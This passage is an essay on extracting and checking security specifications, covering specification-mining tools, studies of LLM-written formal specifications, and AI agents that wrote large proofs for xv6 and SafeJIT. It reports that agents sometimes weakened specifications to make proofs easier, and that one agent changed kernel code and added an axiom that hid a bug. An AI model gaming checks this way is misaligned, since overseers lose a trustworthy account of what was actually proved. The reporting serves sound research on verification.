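Critics of the Common Criteria have long complained that certification rewards manufacturers for producing documents rather than for making products secure. The French certificate for the MULTOS virtual machine partly supports them. It lists 26 assurance requirements, on subjects such as user manuals, delivery procedures and managing development tools. Only one, vulnerability analysis, is mainly about attacking the product. ANSSI, which issued the certificate, warns that certification doesn't guarantee that a product is free of exploitable flaws.

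Counting requirements is a crude measure, because a laboratory may spend far longer on one than on another. Defenders of the system can also fairly reply that the methodology requires evaluators to act as attackers, carry out penetration tests, and assume nothing about whether the design or the code is correct. If an attack within the chosen range succeeds, the product fails, however good its documents are. Evaluators also don't have to rely on imagination, because the manual gives them long lists of weaknesses to look for, much as Shostack recommends for designers.

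The reply is most convincing at the higher levels, where evaluators must examine the design methodically. At the lowest levels, they mainly search public sources for possible weaknesses, so they may miss flaws that nobody has published. The documents themselves are also useful, because a buyer who reads that a kernel needs trusted administrators and a locked room can check whether they have both.

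Documents protect less well against change. GlobalPlatform points out that connected devices often receive regular patches, while smart cards are hard to update. A certificate covers the version the laboratory examined, and under the separation-kernel profile, a kernel modified after delivery no longer counted as the evaluated product. Someone who installed an urgent security fix could therefore have a safer system but lose the benefit of its certificate.

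## Can security specifications be extracted from existing code?

The Common Criteria require manufacturers to write down the threats they considered. Most software has no such document, but its code contains much evidence of what its programmers thought needed protecting. If a kernel checks a user's permissions almost every time it deletes a file, its programmers probably decided that deleting files requires permission. Specification mining tries to recover such rules automatically.

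### Nine callers out of ten

*Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) argues that the biggest obstacle to finding bugs is not knowing which rules to check. Hundreds of developers had shaped Linux's rules without coordinating, and they had documented almost none of them. The team therefore inferred rules from common patterns in the code and treated deviations as suspected bugs.

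Suppose ten functions in a kernel call `delete_file`. Nine of them first call `may_delete`, which checks the user's permission, and the tenth doesn't. A mining tool starts from a template such as "check Y must come before operation X", tries many pairs of functions in it, and counts how often each pair fits. Most pairs occur together by coincidence, so the tool has to rank its suspicions. If a pair fits the template in $e$ cases out of $n$, Engler and colleagues give it the score

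$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}, \qquad p_0 = 0.9 .$$

This score measures how far the observed share is above or below 90%, allowing for the number of cases. Nine out of ten scores 0, three out of four scores −1, 99 out of 100 scores 3, and 999 out of 1,000 scores about 10. A developer working down the list would see the single exception among a thousand long before the tenth caller of `delete_file`, and might stop before reaching that caller if too many reports were false alarms.

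The tenth caller may also be harmless, for example if it removes temporary files at start-up, before anyone has logged in. The count shows only that the caller is unusual, so a person still has to decide whether it is wrong. If only one of the ten callers checked permission, the tool would treat that check as a coincidence. Engler and colleagues accept this because they think programmers are usually right.

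Some errors can be found without counting, because the code contradicts itself. A kernel must not directly use a memory address supplied by an ordinary program, since a hostile program could supply the address of the kernel's own data. It has to copy the program's data with special functions that check the address first. If kernel code passes an address to one of these functions and also uses it directly, one of the two must be a mistake. A checker based on this idea found 35 security holes in Linux and OpenBSD. It found two of them by comparing Linux routines that do the same job, of which 55 treated a certain address as coming from a user and two used it directly.

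The researchers had to give the checker a list of the special copying functions, four for OpenBSD and 28 for Linux. Kernel programmers had written these functions because they knew user programs might be hostile. The attacker model was therefore already in the kernel, and the checker found places where programmers had forgotten to apply it.

### Learning from programs as they run

Ammons, Bodík and Larus instead learned rules from records of running programs in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They assumed that a program that has passed some tests mostly runs correctly, even if its code contains mistakes on rarely used paths. Their tool records a program's calls to a library, extracts short sequences of related calls, and learns a state machine that generates the common sequences. For example, it can learn from a typical network server that a program opens a connection, reads and writes, and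 then closes the connection. A verifier can then search the code for a path that never closes it.

The researchers tested the method on X11, a window system used on Unix. Its manual requires a program claiming ownership of selected text to pass along the time of the event that prompted the claim. When the researchers trained the tool on all the sample programs, it did not find this rule, because there were few programs and several of them broke it. An expert then had to add the programs one at a time and leave out the faulty ones. The resulting state machine closely matched the manual.

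Five of the 16 programs in this second experiment broke the rule. Two had bugs, and the other three used the mechanism harmlessly for a purpose that the manual didn't cover. The programs therefore revealed a gap in the manual, although the expert had needed the manual to recognise faulty programs.

### Looking for security rules in particular

*AutoISES* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) applied the nine-out-of-ten idea to access checks. Given a list of the functions that perform security checks in a system such as Linux, the tool finds which accesses to the kernel's data usually accompany each check, and infers that this group of accesses is a sensitive operation. It then reports places where the code performs the same operation without the check. Describing an operation by the data it touches lets the tool recognise the operation even when programmers have written it differently.

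Two other tools look for mistakes in handling untrusted data. A source is a place where such data enters a program, such as a web form. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if it receives the data unchanged. A database query is a sink because an attacker may have typed a database command into the form instead of a name. A sanitizer is a function that makes the data safe. Once someone has labelled a program's sources, sinks and sanitizers, finding a path from a source to a sink with no sanitizer on it is fairly routine, but large programs call thousands of functions that nobody has labelled.

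Livshits, Nori and colleagues (2009), in *Merlin*, infer the missing labels from how data moves through a program. They assume that most paths from a source to a sink go through a sanitizer. If data passes from `read_form` to `clean` to `run_query`, and we know that the first is a source and the last is a sink, then `clean` is probably a sanitizer. If `clean` also appears between `read_cookie` and `write_page`, those two are more likely to be a source and a sink. Merlin combines many such clues in a factor graph, a method for reasoning with uncertain evidence. Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues (2006), in *From Uncertainty to Belief*, had already used factor graphs to infer specifications from programs.

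Chibotaru, Bichsel and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Taint Specification Inference with Big Code*, simplified the calculation so that their tool, Seldon, could learn from a large collection of Python programs at once. Each function gets a score between 0 and 1 for each role. If data flows from $a$ to $c$ through the functions $b_1, \dots, b_k$, one of the constraints has the form

$$\text{source}(a) + \text{sink}(c) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{sanitizer}(b_i) + C ,$$

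where $C$ is a constant. If $a$ looks like a source and $c$ like a sink, something between them should look like a sanitizer. Seldon looks for scores that violate such constraints as little as possible.

*Identifying Security Critical Properties for the Dynamic Verification of a Processor* (Zhang, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) describes the fourth tool, SCIFinder, which records a processor running programs and collects properties that always held. Most of these have little to do with security, so SCIFinder checks them against known processor bugs that an attacker could exploit. If a property fails when a bug is triggered but holds on the repaired processor, it is probably important for security. SCIFinder uses these examples to train a statistical model, which then picks out similar properties that aren't linked to any known bug.

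The table compares what people gave each tool with what it produced.

| Tool | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer checker of Engler and colleagues | 32 functions that copy user data safely | 35 security holes |
| AutoISES, by Tan and colleagues | a list of security-check functions | 84 rules and 8 vulnerabilities in Linux and Xen |
| Merlin | the labels in an existing analysis tool | 167 confirmed new labels, which exposed 322 more vulnerabilities in ten web applications |
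| Seldon | fewer than 300 labels | almost 7,000 new labels, about 67% of them correct |
| SCIFinder | known exploitable bugs | 19 of 22 properties that experts had written by hand, and three new ones |

All five tools benefited greatly from a little human help, which they needed to identify which patterns were relevant to security. A function that formats dates may appear before a database query as regularly as one that removes hidden commands. Somebody has to know that attackers can hide commands in text, which is capability knowledge, and people learned to look for this partly because attackers did it. SCIFinder's list of bugs similarly reflects what earlier researchers considered a security problem. A prover with no information about minds could run all of these algorithms, but its results would depend on the judgement of people who had thought about attackers.

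Security labels matter less when the aim is only to find misuse of a programming interface. *APISan* describes a tool that infers correct usage by comparing how different pieces of code call the same functions. The tool found 76 previously unknown bugs in 92 million lines of code, including Linux and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. Many such mistakes have security consequences even if the tool does not model an attacker.

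### Models that copy the bug into the specification

Mining tools of this kind work only from what programs do. A language model can also use a description of what a program is supposed to do, so it could in principle detect where the code falls short. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs written by people for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro to write specifications with their reasoning modes switched off, and then ran a verifier on each program.

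With correct programs, the models did best when they saw only the code. The verifier accepted 22.7% of the programs in that case, compared with 18.5% when the models also saw the description, and 9.3% when they saw the description and the function's name and types without its body.

One example shows why a higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily better. The task was to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows by adding every neighbouring cell at each step, which the program correctly calculated as $2n(n-1)+1$. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, so the proof was immediate and would have succeeded even if the formula had been wrong. Given the description as well, it defined the shape step by step, which was closer to the task description, but the verifier couldn't prove that this definition matched the formula.

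For the faulty programs, the models received both the description and the code, but were not told that the code was wrong. They wrote a specification that matched the description and exposed the error for only about a quarter of these programs (26.0% with GPT-5.5, 24.6% with GPT-5.4-mini and 24.3% with DeepSeek-v4-pro). In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the verifier accepted the faulty program. Wang and colleagues classified 74 of these specifications as too weak to detect the error and 111 as "misled", meaning that they described what the faulty code did instead of what the task required. Rules mined from code have the same problem when all the programmers made the same mistake.

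The true success rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers classified specifications automatically by running them on test cases, and couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications, often because they were too complex. Letting the models revise their specifications using the verifier's feedback raised the overall rate from 25.0% to 29.5%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse this way than when it planned the specification first and didn't revise it. Verifier feedback can lead a model to write a specification that matches the code, which helps only if the code is correct.

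The study also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about a program in ordinary language and then judges whether the program is correct. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs) of 0.91, compared with 0.26 for formal specifications. The 0.26 figure is low partly because it counts a rejected faulty program as a failure unless its specification was also faithful. If we count only the verifier's verdicts, GPT-5.5's specifications score about 0.61. That is still much lower than HoarePrompt's score, mainly because the verifier accepted few of the correct programs.

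### How much does a specification say?

A verifier can also accept a specification because it requires nothing of the program. The Java specification `ensures true` requires only that `true` be true when the function finishes, so every program satisfies it. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Most came from six language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama), and the rest came from two older mining tools, Houdini and Daikon. Of these specifications, 22.7% did not constrain the function's result, and in another 5.6% of cases the model had changed the program.

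Spec-Harness measures what the others say. It looks separately at the precondition, which says what inputs the function must handle, and the postcondition, which says what result it must give. One of the test programs swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. For the input "a", a correct postcondition must accept "A", and a complete one must reject every other answer. The measure of completeness is

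$$\frac{\text{wrong outputs that the specification provably rejects}}{\text{wrong outputs for which the verifier reaches a verdict}} .$$

A language model wrote a specification for this program that the verifier accepted, but it required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so "Q" would have been a valid output for "a". Its precondition also excluded "+", although the program handles that character correctly.

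Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications scored at least 75% on both the correctness and the completeness of their postconditions. The verifier accepted Houdini's specifications for 94.2% of the programs in one collection, a far higher share than for any language model. But in 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, which made the theorems vacuous.

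Coding agents wrote adequate specifications more often when they could see the scores as they worked. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, improved from 60% to 75% of tasks on one collection and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, but the verifier accepted fewer of its specifications overall because stronger claims are harder to prove.

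Misu and colleagues get the correct outputs by running the existing program, so their measure can't detect what the program leaves out. If a function deletes files without checking permission, a specification that describes this behavior can score perfectly.

### Writing specifications from a description

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tried to separate skill at writing specifications from skill at proving things about programs. They asked LLMs to write specifications for 164 small programming problems in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. In one problem, a program must sort the items in every third position of a list and leave the rest unchanged. A good specification requires that the output contain the same items as the input, that the other positions stay the same, and that the chosen positions be in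 ascending order, but it leaves the sorting method open.

To test a specification, the researchers substitute specific inputs and outputs into it and ask a language model to prove that the specification accepts them. The specification should accept correct outputs but not wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote specifications that passed for 28.0% of the problems, GPT-5 for 15.2%, Claude 4.5 Opus for 14.6%, GPT-4o for 4.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 1.8% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 1.2%.

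The test itself partly explains these low figures. It could confirm only 30.5% of the specifications written by human experts as accepting all the correct outputs. Gemini was also the prover, and it often failed to find a proof even for carefully reviewed specifications. Its score of 28.0% is therefore close to the highest the test could have given. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are also weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

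Many of the failures were errors in the formal language. Only 7.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1's specifications were valid Rocq, compared with 78.0% of Gemini's. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, where they asked models to complete specifications for 303 C functions. The verifier accepted 31.4%, and 94% of the errors they examined were mistakes about the verifier's own rules rather than faulty general reasoning. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. With the most successful style of prompt, 8.6% of attempts passed an automatic check of the system's behaviour. Models with more training in these languages will probably make fewer such mistakes.

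The contest problems and small functions in these benchmarks usually have no attacker. Contest problems also state everything that matters about the answer, but someone who asks for a password checker may not think to mention how long it takes to reply. A model could get a perfect score on these benchmarks and still omit running time from a password checker's specification.

### Protections that nobody wrote

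If all ten callers of `delete_file` omit the permission check, a mining tool has no deviation to report and might infer that deleting files doesn't need permission. The pointer checker had the same weakness, because it could find a misused address only if the code treated that address as dangerous somewhere.

Other programs can sometimes reveal which checks are missing. Engler and colleagues suggested comparing different versions of Unix, since their system calls should check the same inputs. Similarly, comparing lean-zip with `unzip` could have revealed the missing check on the size listed in a ZIP archive. Standards can also help. Comparing Cryspen's specification with the ML-KEM standard would have exposed the wrong formula.

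The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi is a harder test of extracting security specifications from code. Vanhoef and Piessens found that Windows and iOS devices ignored a repeated message 3, which violated the standard but protected them from the main form of the attack. Checking devices against the standard would have made these safer ones look faulty. The important rule, against reusing nonces, was in encryption research instead.

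Before Spectre became public, neither code nor documents would have been enough to extract a specification that covered it. Programmers had little reason to add barriers against an attack they hadn't heard of, and instruction set manuals didn't describe what mispredicted instructions leave behind.

Rules inferred from what people do can also be wrong. A tool that learned from records of the bank branches Anderson studied might have inferred that the maintenance engineer should have both parts of a cash machine's key, and flagged the few careful managers for deviating from that rule.

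## If machines write the proofs, who writes the specification?

Writing the specification used to be a small part of the work of verification. In 2009, Klein, Heiser and their colleagues reported that seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months and the proof about 20 person-years. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, the specification 4,900 lines, and the proof about 200,000, including libraries and generated parts. CompCert took less work, at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

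AI agents have now made proofs much cheaper, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

### Why large proofs cost so much

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects and found that proof length grows with the square of the statement's size. In earlier work, they had found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, so a statement twice as large takes about four times the work.

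This gives designers a reason to build systems from small parts. Suppose verifying a system with a specification of size $s$ takes effort $cs^2$, where $c$ is a constant. If designers divide it into $k$ independent modules of equal size, the total effort is

$$k \cdot c\left(\frac{s}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{cs^2}{k} .$$

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which presents an operating system built on seL4, argues for narrow interfaces and simple specifications on the grounds that dividing a system into ten modules would cut the proof work to a tenth. The calculation is optimistic, because it extends a pattern in individual lemmas to whole systems and ignores the work of proving that the modules fit together.

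Changes could take a lot of work too. seL4's developers added a single-use capability for replying to messages. The addition changed less than 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives such effort as one reason formal methods have struggled to have much practical impact.

### A kernel proof in 102 days

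*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which tools generated about 331,000 and agents wrote the rest. The October 2026 version of the paper reports that the whole effort took 102 days, including developing the underlying logic.

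Even if both authors worked on nothing else, that is less than seven person-months. They had some advantages over seL4's developers, including Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that run simultaneously and share memory, and an existing model of the RISC-V processor. But their proof covers things that seL4's proofs leave out, such as the boot code, several processor cores, and a disk controller with direct memory access. It applies to the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

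The agents wrote about 190 lines of Rocq for each line of kernel code, compared with about 23 lines of Isabelle per line of C for seL4. Part of the difference comes from proofs about the shell and other programs. The agents also spelled out many steps that a human would have left to an automatic tool, because this made the proofs faster to check. The Claude subscriptions cost less than \$3,000, not counting cloud computers and the researchers' time.

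Changes also take less effort now. Recompiling xv6 can move addresses throughout the binary, which breaks many proofs at once. An agent updated the proofs for a new version of the source code 26 times, and the typical update took 35 minutes and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code required a change to a specification.

### What a reader has to trust

The top-level theorem is about what appears on the console. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that must survive a power cut.

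Rocq checks the proof, but a reader still has to trust the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. The table counts these definitions, excluding the generated copies of the kernel and the disk's contents.

| Part of the theorem's statement | Lines |
|---|---|
| RISC-V processor model | 21,212 |
| Shared memory and the rest of the machine | 1,202 |
| Devices | 1,797 |
| Initial disk image | 37 |
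| What the console may show | 1,591 |

About 94% of these lines describe machines, and people can test such descriptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 short tests to compare the model with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their disk model carried out requests in order, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. The real board could also keep running old instructions after a program had changed them in memory. xv6 lacked an instruction to prevent this, so a new program could have executed leftover code from an earlier one.

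The 1,591 lines about the console are different, because they describe what users should get.

### What the authors had to supply

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. In most of them, they requested a task such as finishing the proof of one function. In the long ones, they made design decisions, telling an agent which abstraction to use or rejecting one it had proposed.

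Agents were good at proving things about a function once it had a clear specification, but bad at finding the right concepts for a large proof. For the file system, they wrote specifications about individual disk blocks, which became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They completed them after they were required to define files, directories and a directory tree as separate concepts.

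The authors also had to decide how to divide the proof into parts. xv6 records changes in a log before making them, so it can recover after a power failure. Under the agents' approach, the proof for every system call had to show that recovery would work for the particular bytes that call had written. The authors instead required a single proof that each logged update happens completely or not at all, which the proofs for the rest of the file system could then rely on.

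The agents needed similar help with concurrency. If a lock protects a counter, the proof can treat the thread holding the lock as the counter's only owner until it releases the lock. The agents could use such rules, but people mostly had to work out which thread should own what.

The project team didn't always know the answer in advance. Three parts of the project took three attempts each, and they blame the failures on not having fully understood the problem. They learned from watching an agent work for days without making progress, then discarded its work and gave a new agent more precise instructions.

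These rulings required engineering knowledge but no knowledge of people's motives, so a better prover could plausibly have made them itself, even without any understanding of minds.

### A fresh disk after every crash

The agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make its proof easier, or redefined a concept so that the result guaranteed less, or even nothing. One agent changed xv6's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. In response, specifications and proofs were put in separate files to make clear which files an agent was supposed to change.

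The top-level theorem also provides some protection. Suppose an agent weakens the specification of a function that writes to the disk. The functions that call it can no longer rely on the missing guarantee, so their proofs fail, and eventually the proof of the top-level theorem does too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore check the intermediate specifications less carefully. But no higher-level proof checks the top-level theorem in the same way.

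For a while, the theorem about crash safety was vacuous. Let $d_k$ be the contents of the disk when the power fails for the $k$th time, and $b_{k+1}$ the contents when the machine next starts. A useful theorem has to assume

$$b_{k+1} = d_k ,$$

since a disk keeps its contents without power. The theorem instead assumed $b_{k+1} = d_0$, where $d_0$ is the original disk image. A kernel with useless recovery code could have satisfied it, because the disk never contained anything to recover.

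An agent had recorded this problem in the project's design notes, which now run to 165,505 lines, but it was in a long list that the authors hadn't read to the end. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to archive the finished parts of the project and it replied that crash safety wasn't finished.

The paper does check for another way a theorem can be empty. Its console theorem limits what xv6 may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it. Running xv6 in an emulator shows that it does respond. This check wouldn't have exposed the mistake about the disk, because the real xv6 would have behaved normally. Breaking the kernel on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend, probably would have exposed it, because the proof should still have succeeded with the recovery code disabled.

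### Small theorems from large proofs

The xv6 proof shows that a user's program can't corrupt the kernel's memory, but it doesn't establish noninterference, so one process might still be able to learn another's secrets. For seL4, proving confidentiality was a separate project that took 27,756 lines of proof and 51 person-months, according to *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017). Agents would presumably reduce that effort too, but somebody would have to ask for the property and decide which flows of information to allow.

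*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes another large proof with a modest conclusion. SafeJIT is an engine that runs programs in a subset of JavaScript and translates the parts that run most often into machine code during execution. Web browsers contain engines of this kind, and attackers target them because any website can give them code to run. Ebner guided AI agents that wrote the engine, the proof and the paper. The theorem is that the engine never crashes, whatever program, files or command-line options it receives.

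The attacker model is strong because it covers every JavaScript program, but the guarantee is limited. Ebner says that the theorem doesn't show that SafeJIT computes the right answers. Writing the wrong data to a permitted place in memory doesn't count as a crash. Invariants inside the proof rule out much of the memory corruption that attackers use, but they aren't part of the theorem, so someone who read only the theorem would underestimate what Ebner's agents proved.

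| Project | Code | Proof | People's time | Main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines | about 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years | the kernel does only what its specification allows |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines | about 1.6 million lines | 102 days, two authors | the console shows only permitted output |
| SafeJIT (2026) | about 6,500 lines | about 485,000 lines | four weeks, one researcher | the engine never crashes |

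### Provers that receive the theorem

Other researchers have used seL4 to measure how well language models can prove theorems that people have already stated. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., February 2026) reports that a fairly small model based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result it cites is 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems.

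In July, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that proved 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems. A small trained model generates one proof step at a time, and the system discards steps that lead to a claim with a counterexample and passes leftover goals to a conventional automatic prover. He and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on a theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. Both models failed, partly because they misused seL4's specialised proof commands.

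That failure is weak evidence about what larger models can do as agents, with time to run the proof checker and correct their mistakes. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026), also from July, reported that agents using Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris without human help. According to *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of F\*, a language for verified programs, agents became able in late 2025 to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

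The results are less reassuring when people do not supply the theorems. Tobias Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including an implementation of TLS 1.3. The automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate claims about the code, but the proofs missed several critical defects. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) found that only 56% of the specifications Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for itself passed the paper's audit.

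One compromise is to let models draft the theorem but not change it afterward. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote both the theorem statements and the proofs for a cryptographic project. Succinct instructed the agents never to change a definition or theorem statement without explicit permission. This rule prevents an agent from quietly making its task easier, but it doesn't correct errors in the first draft.

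*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) already had the subtitle "Specification is the New Bottleneck". At the time, this was hard to reconcile with seL4, whose specification took less than 2% as long as its proof. But suppose agents reduced the work on seL4's proof to seven person-months, about the most that xv6 could have taken. If the specification still took four person-months, it would be more than a third of the total.

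### Killing process zero

The obvious way to divide the work is for people to state the goals and a prover with no model of human minds to do the rest. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested something similar in 2019, and the xv6 project gives some idea of how it might work in practice.

Unix programs can ask the kernel to kill a process by giving its number. In the xv6 kernel, unused slots in the process table have the number 0. If a program asked to kill process 0, xv6 marked the first unused slot as killed, and the next process to use that slot died as soon as it started. This behavior broke none of the kernel's safety invariants, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it because it made the specification of `kill` surprising. They changed the kernel to ignore such requests.

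A prover with no information about people could have written an exact specification of the old behaviour and proved that xv6 satisfied it. To call that behaviour a bug, someone had to know that users don't want their new programs to die because of an earlier request about a process that didn't exist.

This is knowledge about the system's owners and users, not its attackers. Incentive knowledge includes both, but a specification uses them differently. A theorem can cover every program an attacker might run, as seL4's theorems do, but no specification can satisfy every possible owner, because owners want incompatible things.

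xv6's sandbox is an example. The authors added a command that runs an untrusted program without letting it open files or kill other processes. The program can still print to the console, so it could display a fake prompt and pretend to be the shell. The theorem therefore promises nothing about the console's output until the machine restarts. One owner might accept this because a program that can't print anything is useless to them. Another might prefer to block the console, especially on a system where people type passwords. The prover can work out that a fake prompt is possible under one design and impossible under the other, but it has no reason to prefer either.

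Owners are also easier to consult than attackers, although they may disagree with one another or not have thought about what they want.

### Start from needs or from the system?

The UW PLSE essay starts with the needs of a system's owners. A messaging app mainly has to keep messages private and unaltered, while availability may matter more for an online marketplace. When people's needs or the threats to them change, the security proof has to change too, even if the program stays the same.

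Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, start from existing systems and want engineers to write specifications that can serve as test oracles. A test oracle takes a record of what a system did and computes whether the specification allows that behaviour. Engineers can write these checks in an ordinary programming language, begin with one part of the system, and attempt a proof later if they need more assurance.

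Suppose an engineer specifies that `kill` affects only the process whose number it receives. A test on xv6 calls `kill` with process number 0 and then starts a new process, which dies. The oracle rejects the record of this test. The engineer now knows that the kernel violates the specification and has to decide which one to change.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod say that precise specifications tend to expose such open questions about intent. In one of their examples, part of the GCC compiler treats a pointer as a plain number, while another part also takes into account where the pointer came from. The two approaches permit different optimisations. Tests can reveal the conflict, but the people who use and maintain C have to decide what programmers should be able to rely on.

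As with leakage contracts, the essay's argument hardly applies to the hardware definitions behind the xv6 theorem, because tests can check them, but it does apply to the 1,591 lines about the console. Tests can help there too, since people can more easily say whether a new process should die in a particular case than find the problem in a formula. A mind-ignorant prover could generate many odd cases and ask people about them.

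The method has two weaknesses for security. An oracle that judges one run at a time can't detect a violation of noninterference, so the tests would have to compare pairs of runs, as Revizor does for processors. People also can't answer a question that no test raises. If the marketplace's specification doesn't mention availability, every test might pass, and the omission might go unnoticed until someone floods the site with requests.

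### Can anyone check the specification?

Even experts find large theorems hard to read. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in programming languages, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem and its claims about the system well enough to prepare two lectures on it. A company choosing a kernel is unlikely to employ anyone who could do the same.

The xv6 project made its main theorem easier to review. Its specifications of individual functions, with the definitions they rely on, take up 85,030 lines, but they are not part of the final statement, which concerns only what people type and what the console prints. SafeJIT's theorem is shorter still, at a few lines plus the definitions behind them. But the shorter theorems also guarantee less. Someone who wants to run their own program on xv6 can't learn from its main theorem how the kernel will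 handle it, and would have to go back to the longer specifications.

Klein, Heiser and colleagues accepted a cynic's point that a proof may show only that a program has the same bugs as its specification, but replied that the specification is much simpler than the code. Writing the proof also helped them find mistakes in the specification. The first main stage of the proof led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed version. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design.

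People who spend years on a proof end up studying its specification closely. Kaashoek and Zeldovich see not having to inspect their agents' proofs as a benefit, which is reasonable, since Rocq checks them. But it also removes the review that specifications used to get as a side effect. They replaced some of that review by asking agents to attempt proofs from rough specifications, expecting them to fail, and then looking at where the agents got stuck. This finds specifications that are false or too weak to support the next step, but it misses any that are true and useful to the proof yet not what the owner wanted.

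Examples may be more useful than formulas for helping a system's owner judge a specification. The xv6 paper includes a few short console sessions that the theorem allows, forbids or leaves open. In one, the user overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh`, and from then on the system may print anything, even after a restart. The owner can understand this without knowing Rocq, and can say whether it is acceptable.
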